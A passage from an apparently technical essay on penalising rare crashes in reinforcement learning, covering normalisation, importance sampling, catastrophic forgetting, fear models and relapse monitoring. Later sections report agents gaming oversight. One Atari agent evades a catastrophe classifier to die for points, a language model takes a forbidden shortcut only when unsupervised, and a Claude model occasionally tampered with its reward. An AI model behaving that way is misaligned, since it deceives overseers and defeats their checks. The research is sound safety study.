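They tested both methods in a grid world with lava, where the program adjusted the weights during training to keep the rate of stepping on lava near 1%. With joint normalisation, that rate fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the weights were small. This is the opposite of what happens to a large K in the table. The rate may have fallen because even a tiny penalty gets a large score in a group where every attempt missed the goal.

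In a second experiment, they trained a vision-language model to drive, using fixed weights for collisions, leaving the road and other outcomes. Separate normalisation raised the share of ordinary test scenes without an at-fault collision from 88.7% to 93.2%, and the share in which the car stayed on the road from 64.3% to 76.5%. But the model had scored 95.3% and 78.9% before this training, so training made it worse with or without separate normalisation, which didn't make up for badly chosen weights. With automatically adjusted weights, separate normalisation reached 95.7% and 92.8%.

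Under group normalisation, the size of even a small penalty can matter a good deal. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), which penalises language models for long answers, reports that slight changes in the penalty noticeably redirect training. The paper sets the penalty's strength so that an answer of average length with the highest reward in its group doesn't get a negative score. A designer of crash penalties can similarly calculate the scores for a typical group with one crash and check that ordinary failures still score below zero.

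### When a tenth of the success reward was too much

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) directly compared penalty sizes in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*. They trained a small language model to do household tasks in a text-based simulation and to shop on a simulated website. The model often repeated actions that did nothing, so they penalized every step that produced an observation it had already seen in that episode.

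A penalty of 1/10 of the success reward destabilised training, 1/40 clearly improved performance, and 1/100 made little difference. In a separate comparison on the household tasks, with one training run per setting, the agent with the 1/40 penalty succeeded in 57.8% of test episodes after 100 training steps, compared with 39.1% without a penalty.

Even a penalty of a tenth of the success reward could add up to a large amount, because the agent could receive it many times in an episode. Early in training with the 1/40 penalty, episodes lasted about 47 steps and about 63% of steps repeated an observation, which works out to roughly 30 penalties per episode. At 1/40 each, they total 0.75 of the success reward, and at 1/10 they would total three times the success reward. The agent was succeeding in only about 11% of training episodes at that stage, so the larger penalty would have outweighed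 almost everything else it could learn from. This may explain the instability, but the paper doesn't report a cause.

Dupty and colleagues trained the agent with PPO, which estimates values with a separate network instead of using group normalisation, so the instability can't have come from the effect in the table above. The experiment also involved frequent, unproductive actions rather than catastrophes. The result shows that the useful range of penalties can be narrow, but 1/40 isn't a guide to how large a crash penalty should be. An agent might receive a crash penalty once in a million episodes, and a penalty that small would then have almost no effect on the best policy.

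### Simulating more crashes

If crashes are too rare, the designer can make the simulator produce more of them and then correct for the change. This is called importance sampling. Suppose a car crashes only when its brakes fail, which happens in one episode in a million, and its current policy never leaves enough room to stop without them. The designer makes the brakes fail in one simulated episode in ten. To correct for this, the training program multiplies the contribution of each brake-failure episode by its real probability divided by its simulated one:

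0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001

Contributions from other episodes get a weight of about 1.11. The estimate of the expected crash penalty is still correct on average, but reaching 10% precision now takes about 900 episodes instead of 100 million. The method also makes the penalty easier to learn from. With K = 10 million, each simulated crash contributes a weighted penalty of 100, so the agent gets frequent, moderate penalties instead of a rare, very large one.

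Leaving out the weights has about the same effect as multiplying K by 100,000, and the agent may learn not to drive at all. The weights also have to be accurate. If brakes fail ten times as often as the designer assumes, the agent trains as though K were a tenth of its intended size.

Real traffic has many more variables than one pair of brakes. Liu and Feng point out that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most such methods handle only short scenes with few other vehicles. For example, if changing the probabilities of one variable multiplies the average squared weight by 1.1, changing 100 independent variables in the same way multiplies it by 1.1^100, or about 14,000.

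One response is to adjust the probabilities in stages, using earlier simulations to find which changes produce accidents. In 2018, Duchi, Tedrake and their co-authors used such an adaptive method to estimate the accident probability of a complete driving system on a simulated highway. They were testing a finished system, but during training the policy keeps changing. The scenes that make it crash change too, so the designer has to keep updating the simulation.

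The designer can also restart the simulator from dangerous situations. The car with slipping brakes crashes once in 100,000 approaches if it starts braking eight cells from the wall, because its brakes have to slip five times in a row. The designer can run 1,000 attempts from each of the five cells where the brakes might slip, measure the slip rate at each, and multiply the five rates together. These 5,000 short runs estimate the crash rate with a relative error of about 21%. Counting complete crashes would take about 2.2 million approaches to reach the same precision. Restarting works because each slip is a near miss that helps estimate the crash rate, and because the simulator can start the car in any cell.

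### Searching for failures

If a designer doesn't know which situations are dangerous, a search program can vary the weather, the road or the behaviour of other cars until the agent crashes. The search can find failures that random simulation would miss, but it doesn't show how often they would occur in practice, so the designer can't calculate a weight. Training on the crashes without one amounts to choosing a larger K for the kinds of crash that the search happens to find.

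A simpler method is to concentrate training on the most difficult examples already in the data. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) trains a driving network from examples instead of rewards, and updates it only on the examples with the largest errors in each batch. The paper reports a significant improvement on rare events, but somewhat worse performance on common ones. The method can select only from examples in the data, so it can't supply a crash if 100,000 episodes include none.

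Liu and Feng mention "shadow mode testing", which Tesla has proposed as a way to find useful events in real driving. The software runs in the background while a person drives, and the company looks for moments when the software would have acted differently from the driver. Liu and Feng found no published details, so it's unclear how many useful events the method provides.

### Estimating crashes separately

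The designer can also train one network to estimate the task reward and another to estimate the crash probability. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) use separate reward and cost networks in *CSPO*. They argue that ordinary penalty methods need carefully tuned and often large penalties, and that without them the policies are too cautious or keep breaking the safety limit.

With separate networks, the crash estimate stays between 0 and 1 even if K = 10 million, so a crash no longer distorts the estimates of task reward. The training program multiplies the crash estimate by K only when it compares actions. The estimate still has to be very accurate, because an error of one in a million in the crash probability becomes an error of 10 when multiplied by K. The agent also needs as many crashes as before to learn the probability.

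If the program combines the two estimates and then clips or normalises the result, K can lose its effect again. In *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) keep the two separate for longer by calculating one gradient for efficient driving and another for safety, then combining them in a way that reduces the conflict between them. They report almost no safety violations in simulated traffic on multi-lane roads. Because the rule for combining the gradients also affects how the agent trades progress against safety, a designer can't tell from K alone what crash rate the agent will accept.

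### Penalizing danger before a crash

Penalizing the agent earlier, for events that can lead to a crash, gives it more examples to learn from. Suppose a car comes too close to another vehicle in one episode in 100, and one in 10,000 of those close approaches ends in a crash. The crash probability is again one in a million. Penalizing each close approach by K/10,000 gives the same average penalty per episode as penalizing each crash by K. With K = 10 million, the penalty is 1,000 per close approach, and the agent can estimate the average to within 10% after about 10,000 episodes.

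The risk term that Abouelazm and colleagues added to their driving reward is a penalty of this type. When there is no simple measure such as distance, a second network can learn to recognise states that tend to come before a crash, as in the "fear model" described in the next section.

Some methods apply the warning to the policy's average cost instead of to individual states. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty that rises as the average cost approaches its limit. If the average is below the limit by a margin m, the penalty is −(1/τ) log m, where τ sets how sharply the penalty rises. The push away from the limit is five times as strong at a margin of 0.1 as at 0.5. Very close to the limit, the penalty becomes linear, so it stays finite if the policy crosses the limit.

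This kind of warning depends on an estimate of the average cost. If the cost counts only crashes and the limit is one in a million, the estimate will be zero after 100,000 crash-free episodes, and the program can't detect whether the policy is approaching the limit. The method is more useful when the cost includes frequent events, such as close approaches.

An early penalty works well only if the warning accurately predicts the risk of a crash. The calculation above assumes that every close approach has the same one-in-10,000 chance of a crash. If passing a parked car at low speed is much less risky than following a truck closely on a highway, using the same penalty for both makes the agent too cautious in the first case and not cautious enough in the second.

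## Why trained agents start crashing again

An agent that has learned to avoid crashes can start crashing again if training continues, even if the task and rewards stay the same. Once the agent stops crashing, its recent experience contains no crashes, and a neural network trained on that experience can lose what it learned about them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, where "catastrophic" refers to how badly the network forgets, not to crashes.

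### How forgetting happens

The simplest agents keep a table with one value for each action in each state. For the car with reliable brakes, the entry for driving on with four cells to go falls to −71.9 during training, and the agent then brakes there. That entry changes only if the agent drives on from that cell, so it stays at −71.9 through a million safe trips and the agent keeps braking.

A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so an update for one state can change the estimates for others. As long as the training data includes crashes, they correct any estimate that makes a crash look too attractive. Without them, the agent can go through a cycle:

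1. The agent crashes often, and the network learns low values for the actions that lead to crashes.
2. The agent stops choosing those actions, and crashes disappear from its new experience.
3. Updates based on ordinary driving change the weights, which also changes the estimates for dangerous states.
4. The estimate for a dangerous action rises above the estimate for the safe one, and the agent crashes.
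5. The new crashes lower the estimate again.

A larger penalty K may push the estimate lower, so the estimate takes longer to drift back up, but the larger penalty doesn't add any crashes to the data in the meantime.

How quickly crashes leave the data depends on the algorithm. On-policy algorithms such as PPO train on experience the current policy has just produced, then discard it. Off-policy algorithms such as deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the value of each action, train on samples from a replay buffer of past experience. If the buffer holds the latest million steps, the last crash stays in it for a million steps, but the network rarely trains on it. With 100 crash steps in the buffer and 32 steps per update, only about one update in 300 includes a crash. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues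 point out that keeping all past experience doesn't solve the problem either, because crashes become an ever smaller share of it.

Random exploration can help keep the estimate low by causing occasional crashes. If the car picks at random between braking and driving on 1% of the time, it drives on with four cells to go, and crashes, in one approach out of 200. On a real road, each of these crashes is an accident. In a simulator they do no damage, and the main danger is that the designer stops training at a bad point in the cycle.

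Lipton and colleagues built a toy game called Adventure Seeker to show the problem. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn, the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise, and earns a reward equal to the position. Leaving this range ends the episode. The best policy is to climb to the right and turn back before the edge. A DQN learns to do this quickly, but after more training it starts always moving right and falls off.

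Reward rises toward the right everywhere on the hill, which helps explain the direction of the collapse: a network that no longer trains on falls can extend that pattern past the edge. Falling carried no penalty, but a player near the top who falls gives up almost 1 point of reward per turn, so the best policy is to stay on the hill. The collapse is therefore a failure of training, not of the reward function.

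### Testing a very large penalty

*Trial without Error*, by William Saunders and three co-authors, tested whether a large enough penalty would prevent relapses. The researchers used three Atari video games and declared one outcome in each to be a catastrophe:

- In Pong, the agent moves its paddle close to the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, it shoots its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, it loses a life on the first level.

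The agent can avoid each of these catastrophes at the last moment, so it doesn't need to plan far ahead. A person watched the early training and blocked every catastrophic action. After that, one group of agents could still take catastrophic actions but received a penalty for each catastrophe. For another group, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking, and the agents received a penalty for each blocked attempt.

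In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best return that unsupervised agents had achieved, by 46 in Pong and 15,000 in Road Runner, so no reward after a catastrophe could make up for it. The penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, which caused more than 10,000 in each game. But the penalised agents' catastrophe rate didn't appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games.

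With a penalty this large, the best policy never crashes on purpose, but it might still accept a small risk of crashing. One catastrophe per 100 Pong episodes lowers the average return by less than a point, which could be worthwhile if using the bottom of the screen helped the agent win more points. To find the cause, the researchers counted how often the Pong agent with the classifier attempted a catastrophic action, both with learning on and with learning off. They also compared choosing actions at random according to the policy's probabilities with always choosing the most probable action.

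| Learning | Choice of action | Attempted catastrophes per episode | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Random | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| On | Deterministic | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| Off | Random | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Off | Deterministic | 0 | 0 |

The classifier blocked the agent's attempts at catastrophic actions, so none of them became an actual catastrophe. When learning was turned off, the attempts became rare or stopped, so neither random choice nor an accepted risk explains most of them. The researchers concluded that forgetting was the problem. They also found that, in the policy of an agent that had mastered Pong, the probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten.

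While they were still learning, agents that chose actions deterministically attempted more catastrophic actions than agents that chose randomly. This may be because a deterministic agent always takes the most probable action, even when that action is catastrophic.

Turning learning off preserves whatever policy the agent has at that moment, so if the researchers had done so when the probability was 0.3, they would have kept a dangerous policy. The experiment shows that continued learning causes the attempts. The loss of crash examples is a likely reason, but noisy updates might have the same effect even with crashes in the data. A more direct test would add old crashes to every batch and check whether the attempts stop.

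The other two games provide weaker evidence. In Space Invaders, the training code clipped rewards to +1 or −1, so shooting one invader made up for shooting a barrier. That agent may have kept causing catastrophes because it gained by doing so. In Road Runner, the penalised agent sometimes got stuck in a policy that made it die quickly. This looks like forgetting, but the researchers reported the test with learning turned off only for Pong.

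### When the agent crashes for a higher score

Crashes can also return because the agent learns that crashing can increase its reward. In Road Runner, an agent that hasn't mastered the second level earns more points on the first, so it can raise its score by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level.

The classifier was supposed to prevent this, and at first the agent rarely died. After 16 million frames, it got around an early version of the classifier by waiting in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote, the character that chases it. Deaths in that corner looked unlike the classifier's training examples, so the classifier presumably missed them, in which case the agent received no penalty. The death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the classifier, which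 reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

More reminders of past crashes wouldn't have stopped this agent, because it was responding correctly to the rewards it received. The score helps distinguish this problem from forgetting. Deaths and score rose together when the agent learned the trick, whereas several brief increases in deaths earlier in training had coincided with lower scores.

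### Fear models

Lipton and colleagues argue that a large penalty doesn't help a DQN, because its effect disappears once the crashes leave the replay buffer. They instead train a second network, called a fear model, to predict whether a state will lead to a crash within a few steps. It works as follows:

1. When the agent crashes, the program copies the last few states before the crash into a danger buffer. The number of states it copies is called the fear radius.
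2. It copies states from further back, and from stretches without a crash, into a safe buffer.
3. After every step, it trains the fear model on a batch drawn half from the danger buffer, with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with the label 0.
4. When it updates the DQN, it subtracts the fear model's output, multiplied by a number λ called the fear factor, from the value the DQN is learning to predict.

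The new learning target for an ordinary step is

target = reward + highest estimated value in the next state − λ × fear of the next state

On the last step of an episode, the target is the reward minus λ. The program raises λ gradually from zero because the researchers found that training was more stable that way.

Crashes are rare enough that the danger buffer can keep all of them. The fear model therefore still trains on old crashes after they have left the replay buffer, and it penalises the agent for approaching danger even if the agent hasn't crashed for a long time.

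The fear model overestimates the probability of a crash because half of its training examples come from the danger buffer and the other half are safe. Suppose one visited state in 1,000 comes just before a crash, and a particular kind of state leads to a crash 1% of the time. The model would output about 0.91 for that kind of state. The formulas for K depend on the true probability, so a designer can't use them to choose λ.

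Adding fear changes the reward function, so the best policy under the new rewards could be worse at the original task. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this loss when ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the original best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in dangerous states, fear lowers its average reward per step by at most λε. The new best policy does at least as well under the new rewards, so it also loses at most λε of the original reward. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With λ = 40, the value used for Adventure Seeker, the limit rises to 0.4, which is a weak guarantee when the maximum reward is 1.

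This bound assumes an accurate fear model. A second theorem allows for errors and shows that the extra loss shrinks as the model trains on more examples. Both theorems are about the best policy's task reward, so they don't guarantee that a trained agent will crash less often.

In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, the pole-balancing task, an ordinary DQN settled at a constant crash rate. With a short fear radius, some of the fear agents survived for millions of steps while others kept crashing. In the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves, too late to keep the pole from falling. The researchers therefore used a radius of 20. In the more successful runs, the model often output values between 0.1 and 0.5, which may have helped the agent distinguish mild danger from certain failure.

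The results on Atari games were mixed. The researchers used a fear radius of 5 and λ = 0.5, and counted every lost life as a crash:

- In Asteroids, the fear agent scored higher and crashed less often.
- In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, it learned to score, while the ordinary DQN never earned any reward.
- In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, it scored higher but crashed about as often as the ordinary DQN.

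The Freeway result shows that fear can speed up learning, but it is weak evidence about forgetting because the agent without fear never learned the task. In Seaquest, the researchers suggest that the agent may have traded lives for points, which is plausible given the size of the fear factor. A death reduces the reward by about 0.5 on each of the last five steps, or 2.5 in total. If each fish is worth 1, as it would be with clipped rewards, shooting three more fish more than offsets the penalty for a death.

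The comparison doesn't isolate the fear model's effect, because the paper describes no crash penalty for the ordinary DQNs. In the two toy tasks, a crash only ended the episode, and in the Atari games the agent could lose a life without losing any points. The fear agents lost λ at the end of an episode, which works like a crash penalty. They also received early warnings and kept a permanent store of dangerous states. Any of these differences could explain the improvement, and an ordinary DQN with a penalty of 40 might also have learned to stay on the hill.

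Lipton and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, training the DQN more often on catastrophic states. It didn't improve on the ordinary DQN, and they concluded that the agent needs a wider danger zone. But without a crash penalty, replaying a crash teaches the network only that no reward follows it, so the same remedy might work better with a penalty.

### Learning fear from supplied examples

A fear model of this kind still can't learn until the agent has crashed. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to avoid this by supplying their own examples. Their agent had to reach a goal in a simulated street, and stepping off the sidewalk ended the episode without a penalty. They trained a memory network on 38 short sequences that approached the danger and 38 that didn't. During PPO training, the agent received a penalty when its recent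 steps resembled the dangerous sequences closely enough.

The researchers varied the similarity threshold at which the penalty applied. Episodes could last up to 150 steps.

| Agent | Average episode length | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 115 | 0 |
| Low threshold (0.25) | 129 | 0.001 |
| Middle threshold (0.60) | 135 | 0.000 |
| High threshold (0.95) | 108 | 0.001 |

With low and middle thresholds, the agents survived longer but almost never reached the goal. Earlier methods that learned from a known optimal policy averaged 0.769. The paper's abstract describes the agent as "able to solve" environments of this kind, but these results don't support that claim.

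An earlier design by the same group recognised single images instead of sequences, and episodes with it averaged only 61 steps in the new experiments. It always produced at least a small penalty, so the agent could get a higher total reward by ending the episode early, like the car that received a penalty for every step it waited.

Because the designer supplies the examples, this kind of fear shouldn't depend on how recently the agent crashed. Sanchez and colleagues didn't test whether it prevents forgetting over longer training.

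### Do current algorithms still forget?

The studies of Pong and Adventure Seeker are from 2017 and 2018 and used small networks. Experiments from 2026 show that current algorithms still forget when the task changes.

In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents to park a simulated car in four kinds of parking space, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. They compared PPO, the off-policy algorithm SAC, and Drama, which learns a model of the environment and trains a PPO agent inside it. When training moved from perpendicular to diagonal spaces, PPO and Drama quickly lost most of their ability to park in perpendicular ones.

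SAC kept that ability until about step 1,250,000. Its performance then began to fall, even though perpendicular parking still made up a quarter of the data in its million-step replay buffer. When the researchers mixed all four tasks throughout training, the agents learned each one about as well as when they trained on it alone. The networks were therefore large enough for all four, and the forgetting came from the order of the data.

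In these results, a failure to park could be either a crash or running out of time. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) measured safety directly in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. A simulated robot arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. The task changed every two million steps, but the rule about the mug stayed the same. An algorithm called CPO, which limits how much unsafe behaviour occurs on average, tipped the mug much more when the task changed from the faucet to the button. Forgetting explains this better than unfamiliar movements do, because the same thing happened when the button task returned later in training, after the agent had already practised it.

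The researchers avoided this increase by combining PPO with a fixed penalty for tilting the mug and a method called elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to weights that mattered in earlier tasks. The penalty was 5 per degree of tilt on every step, or 450 per step for a mug lying flat. But the agent completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for CPO, so it may have protected the mug partly by doing very little. Weight consolidation without the penalty didn't reduce the total cost, which suggests that the penalty caused most of the improvement. However, the researchers didn't test the penalty without weight consolidation, so the contribution of each is uncertain.

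All of these experiments change the task, which alters the training data more abruptly than a gradual decline in crashes would. There seems to be no test from 2025 or 2026 in which a current algorithm keeps training on one unchanged task and its crash rate rises again. The SAC result supports the proposed mechanism, since the agent lost its skill as the old data left the buffer. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) also found that smaller replay buffers led to high and unstable forgetting in Q-learning, the method that DQNs use. These experiments don't settle how far this applies to the much larger networks in language models.

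### Keeping old crashes in training

Some current methods still use separate buffers for dangerous and safe experience. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a network to predict whether a four-legged robot will fall in the next few steps. Every training batch contains a fixed share of unsafe examples, because otherwise the network could forget earlier kinds of failure as falls became rare. They use the network's predictions to correct the robot's actions rather than penalise them.

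A danger buffer can bias what the agent learns if crashes depend on chance. Suppose the program trains the car with slipping brakes and saves only the approaches that end in a crash. In that data, braking with four cells to go always fails. If those examples dominate training, the agent learns that braking is as dangerous as driving on. The program also needs to save escapes from the same states, keeping crashes and escapes in the proportions in which they occur.

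Saved experience is harder to reuse with PPO because it comes from older policies. In a simulator, the designer can instead restart some episodes from saved dangerous states, so that the current policy produces fresh data there. *Self-ReSET* (2026) similarly stores the beginnings of a language model's unsafe chains of reasoning and trains the model to continue from them to a safe answer. It doesn't show whether models relapse without this practice in recovering.

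Another option is to limit how the network can change. One such method, elastic weight consolidation, helped PPO only modestly in the parking experiments. PPO's success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 90 percentage points without the method and by 76 with its best setting. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) imposes a strict limit by calculating a range for every weight. As long as all the weights stay within their ranges, the policy provably chooses a safe action in every listed dangerous state. After each update, the program moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest end of that range. In two small grid worlds, the agent stayed safe in the original task and earned as much in the new one as an agent without the limits. The method requires a complete list of dangerous states and actions, which is rarely available for a robot or a car.

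### What to monitor

Counting crashes during ordinary training is a slow way to detect a relapse. Suppose the agent enters a dangerous state once in 10,000 episodes, and its probability of taking the crashing action there rises to 0.3. It will then crash only about once in 33,000 episodes. The designer can detect the change much sooner by keeping a fixed set of dangerous states and regularly checking what the policy would do in each.

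The set should contain states where at least one action leads towards a crash and at least one avoids it. Early training is a good time to collect them, because the agent is still crashing often. The set needs states at different distances from a crash, because the Cart-Pole results show that the last five steps may already be too late to avoid one. The designer should also keep some of these states out of the danger buffer. Otherwise, a good result may only show that the network has learned those particular examples.

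If a single action causes the crash, the designer can read that action's probability directly from the policy. If the crash takes several steps, the designer has to run the simulator many times from the state being tested. For example, 300 runs without a crash give 95% confidence that the crash probability from that state is below about 1%. The agent should choose actions the same way in these tests as it will in use, because random and deterministic choice gave very different results in Pong.

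The designer should record the result for each state separately, because averages can hide a serious problem. Anisimov and colleagues retrained agents with ordinary PPO on new layouts of the two grid worlds, then tested them on the original ones:

| Grid world | Dangerous states where the agent still acts safely | Episodes without an unsafe event |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 88% | 10% |
| Poisoned Apple | 93% | 100% |

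In Frozen Lake, the agent had become unsafe in only a few states, but it usually passed through one of them. In Poisoned Apple, it avoided the states where it had become unsafe, so counting unsafe episodes would not have revealed the change. A different starting point or a later update could lead the agent back into those states.

Checks also have to be frequent, because the probability of crashing can rise and fall again during training. If a relapse lasts for 100 updates and the designer checks every 1,000, the designer has a one in ten chance of noticing it. Reading probabilities from the policy usually takes little compute, so the designer can do it after every update. The slower simulator runs can wait until the program saves a version of the agent, but they should always include the version the designer intends to use.

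When the crash probability rises, the designer should stop training and compare the agent's current and earlier returns, excluding all penalties from both. If the return has fallen, forgetting is a likely cause, and the designer can go back to the last version that passed and add more dangerous states to the training data. If the return has risen, the agent may have found a way to gain reward by crashing, as in Road Runner, and the designer needs to correct the rewards or the crash detector. If an agent keeps learning after deployment, each new version needs the same checks before it takes control.

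## Testing whether the agent avoids the harm or only the penalised event

An agent can pass every check for relapse and still cause harm, because the training program can't penalise harm directly. It applies a penalty when a contact sensor fires, an action breaks a written rule, or a person labels an action as bad. An agent may learn to avoid these events without avoiding the harm that the designer wants to prevent.

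### How penalised events and harm come apart

Sometimes harm goes undetected. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models in a small grid world called Absent Supervisor, where the shortest route to a goal crosses a forbidden square. The agent loses points for crossing that square only if a supervisor is present, and it can see whether one is. A hidden score, not used in training, subtracts the points either way.

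The largest model reached an observed score of about 40, roughly the highest possible, so it must usually have gone round the square when the supervisor was there. Its hidden score was only about 25, which shows that it still took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. Çağatan and Zhao attribute their results to poor exploration, with the models settling on the shortcut before they find the safe route. But better exploration would probably not have helped this model, since taking the shortcut only when unsupervised is the best policy for the rewards it received. The scores are approximate, and the run stopped before training had fully converged.

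A larger penalty K can make up for a sensor that misses crashes at random. The delivery robot described earlier earns 10 by road and 8 by footbridge. With a 1% crash risk on the road, it uses the footbridge only if K exceeds 190. If its sensor misses half of all crashes at random, K has to exceed 380. But if the sensor fails only in the dark, and the robot can tell when it is dark, no value of K will keep it off the road at night.

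A detector can also penalise harmless actions. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small language model on customer-service tasks with a penalty for breaking procedural rules. A fixed program identified the violations in one version, and the model judged its own actions in another. The self-judging model caught every violation, but about 6% of the actions it flagged were harmless. After training, it averaged 0.94 violations per episode and never completed a task, compared with 0.38 violations and a 33% success rate for the model trained with the fixed program. Li and Shi attribute the difference to the false alarms. The evidence is weak because they ran each version only three times, and one successful run and two failures would produce that 33%.

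False alarms also put an upper limit on K. Suppose a loose plank on the footbridge sets off the robot's crash sensor on 0.5% of crossings. The expected return is now 8 − 0.005K by footbridge and 9.9 − 0.01K by road. The footbridge has the higher return only if K exceeds 380, but above 1,600 both returns are negative and the robot does best by staying where it is. If the plank set off the sensor on 1% of crossings, the road would have the higher return at any K.

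Other harms never occur in training. Suppose an agent that manages servers is penalised for deleting files and later gains access to the company's email. Even if every deletion was detected in training, the agent has had no chance to learn what happens if it sends customer records to a stranger, and a larger penalty for deleting files wouldn't teach it that. Whether the agent is careful with email depends on what the earlier penalties changed in its network, and researchers disagree about that.

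### Incentive or reinforcement

Alex Turner argued in "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022) that reward strengthens the computations that led to a rewarded action, and he rejected the view that a trained agent comes to pursue reward. By the same reasoning, a penalty weakens the computations that led to a penalised action, rather than acting as an incentive, like a fine. What the agent avoids later depends on which computations training happened to weaken.

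Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations the robot has just performed, such as recognising trash and grasping it. The robot may later learn what the button does, but training has never strengthened a tendency to press it, so Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to seize the button.

If a car has only ever crashed into grey walls, the penalty might weaken its tendency to keep driving when something solid is ahead, or only when something grey is ahead. In the second case, the car would still avoid grey walls after the penalty was switched off, but it might hit a red wall even if crashes were still penalised.

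The possibilities lead to different behaviour when causing harm would help the agent with its task:

| Situation | Agent pursues reward | Agent learned a narrow habit | Agent avoids the harm itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm, and the agent knows no penalty can follow | Causes it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| New kind of harm, and the agent expects a penalty | Avoids it | May cause it | Avoids it |
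| New kind of harm, and the agent knows no penalty can follow | Causes it | May cause it | Avoids it |

Turner's account allows for either of the last two columns, depending on the training history. All three agents behave alike in training, where the harm is familiar and a penalty follows it.

### The case for each view

The argument for the incentive view is that pursuing reward works in almost every training task, while a habit such as braking for walls works in only a few. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues therefore expect further reinforcement learning to make models more likely to discover this strategy and rely on it (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). Language models also don't have to discover the idea of reward, since they have read about it before reinforcement learning begins. *Demand characteristics a threat model for reward seeking* argues that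 they can reason about what the training process is assessing, and that training amplifies this reasoning because it happens to produce high-reward answers. On this account, a model can come to pursue whatever the grader (the program that scores its work) rewards, even if it started with no bad goal.

Turner replies that selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies it. If the agent gets a reward only for reaching the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He also points to an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a Claude model towards tampering with its own reward function, which the model did in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. In much of what researchers call reward hacking, the model instead finds an unintended way to pass a test, without tampering with the reward signal.

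Critics object that Turner's argument covers too few systems, since he limited it to algorithms such as PPO that adjust a policy directly from rewards. An agent that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward does aim at reward, or at least at its own prediction of it. But switching off the penalty might not change this agent's behaviour either, because it may keep predicting the penalty it saw in training.

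Turner has since accepted part of the criticism. He now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models learn the concept of reward before reinforcement learning starts. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce this pursuit spontaneously.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that the rival predictions share the premise that training favours motivations that lead to highly rewarded behaviour. The post, published on Redwood Research's site, uses "motivation" only as a tool for predicting an AI's decisions and doesn't claim that the network contains anything corresponding to one. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment, depending on the motivation. A low crash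 rate in training therefore can't show whether the agent avoids the harm or only the penalised event.

The incentive view seems less plausible for a robot or car trained from scratch on sensor readings, because such an agent has no obvious way to represent the training process as separate from its environment. The practical question is which features of the environment the agent's avoidance depends on. For a language model, both views are plausible, and experiments have begun to distinguish between them.

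### Agents that keep their skills and pursue the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies agents that remain competent in a new setting but pursue something other than the training reward. In its best-known example, an agent is rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learns to run to the right. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still gets past the obstacles but heads for the right-hand end.

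This result fits Turner's account well. The reward strengthened "run right" because running right always led to the coin. A defender of the incentive view could answer that the agent was pursuing reward but was mistaken about where to find it. Experiments may be unable to distinguish these two descriptions in an agent this simple.

The agent in this example also kept avoiding obstacles while it pursued the wrong goal, which shows that avoidance and goals can generalise differently. An agent trained with a crash penalty could fail in the opposite way, reaching the right destination but recognising only the kinds of obstacle it trained on.

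*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes this failure from incompetence because the remedies differ. A car that hits a canal barrier because it misjudges its stopping distance should improve with a better model of how it moves. If the car instead systematically misestimates reward and so rates driving into water as harmless, a better model of its movement may only help it reach the water more efficiently.

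### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested the incentive view more directly by checking whether a model would behave differently if only its beliefs about the grader changed. They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training.

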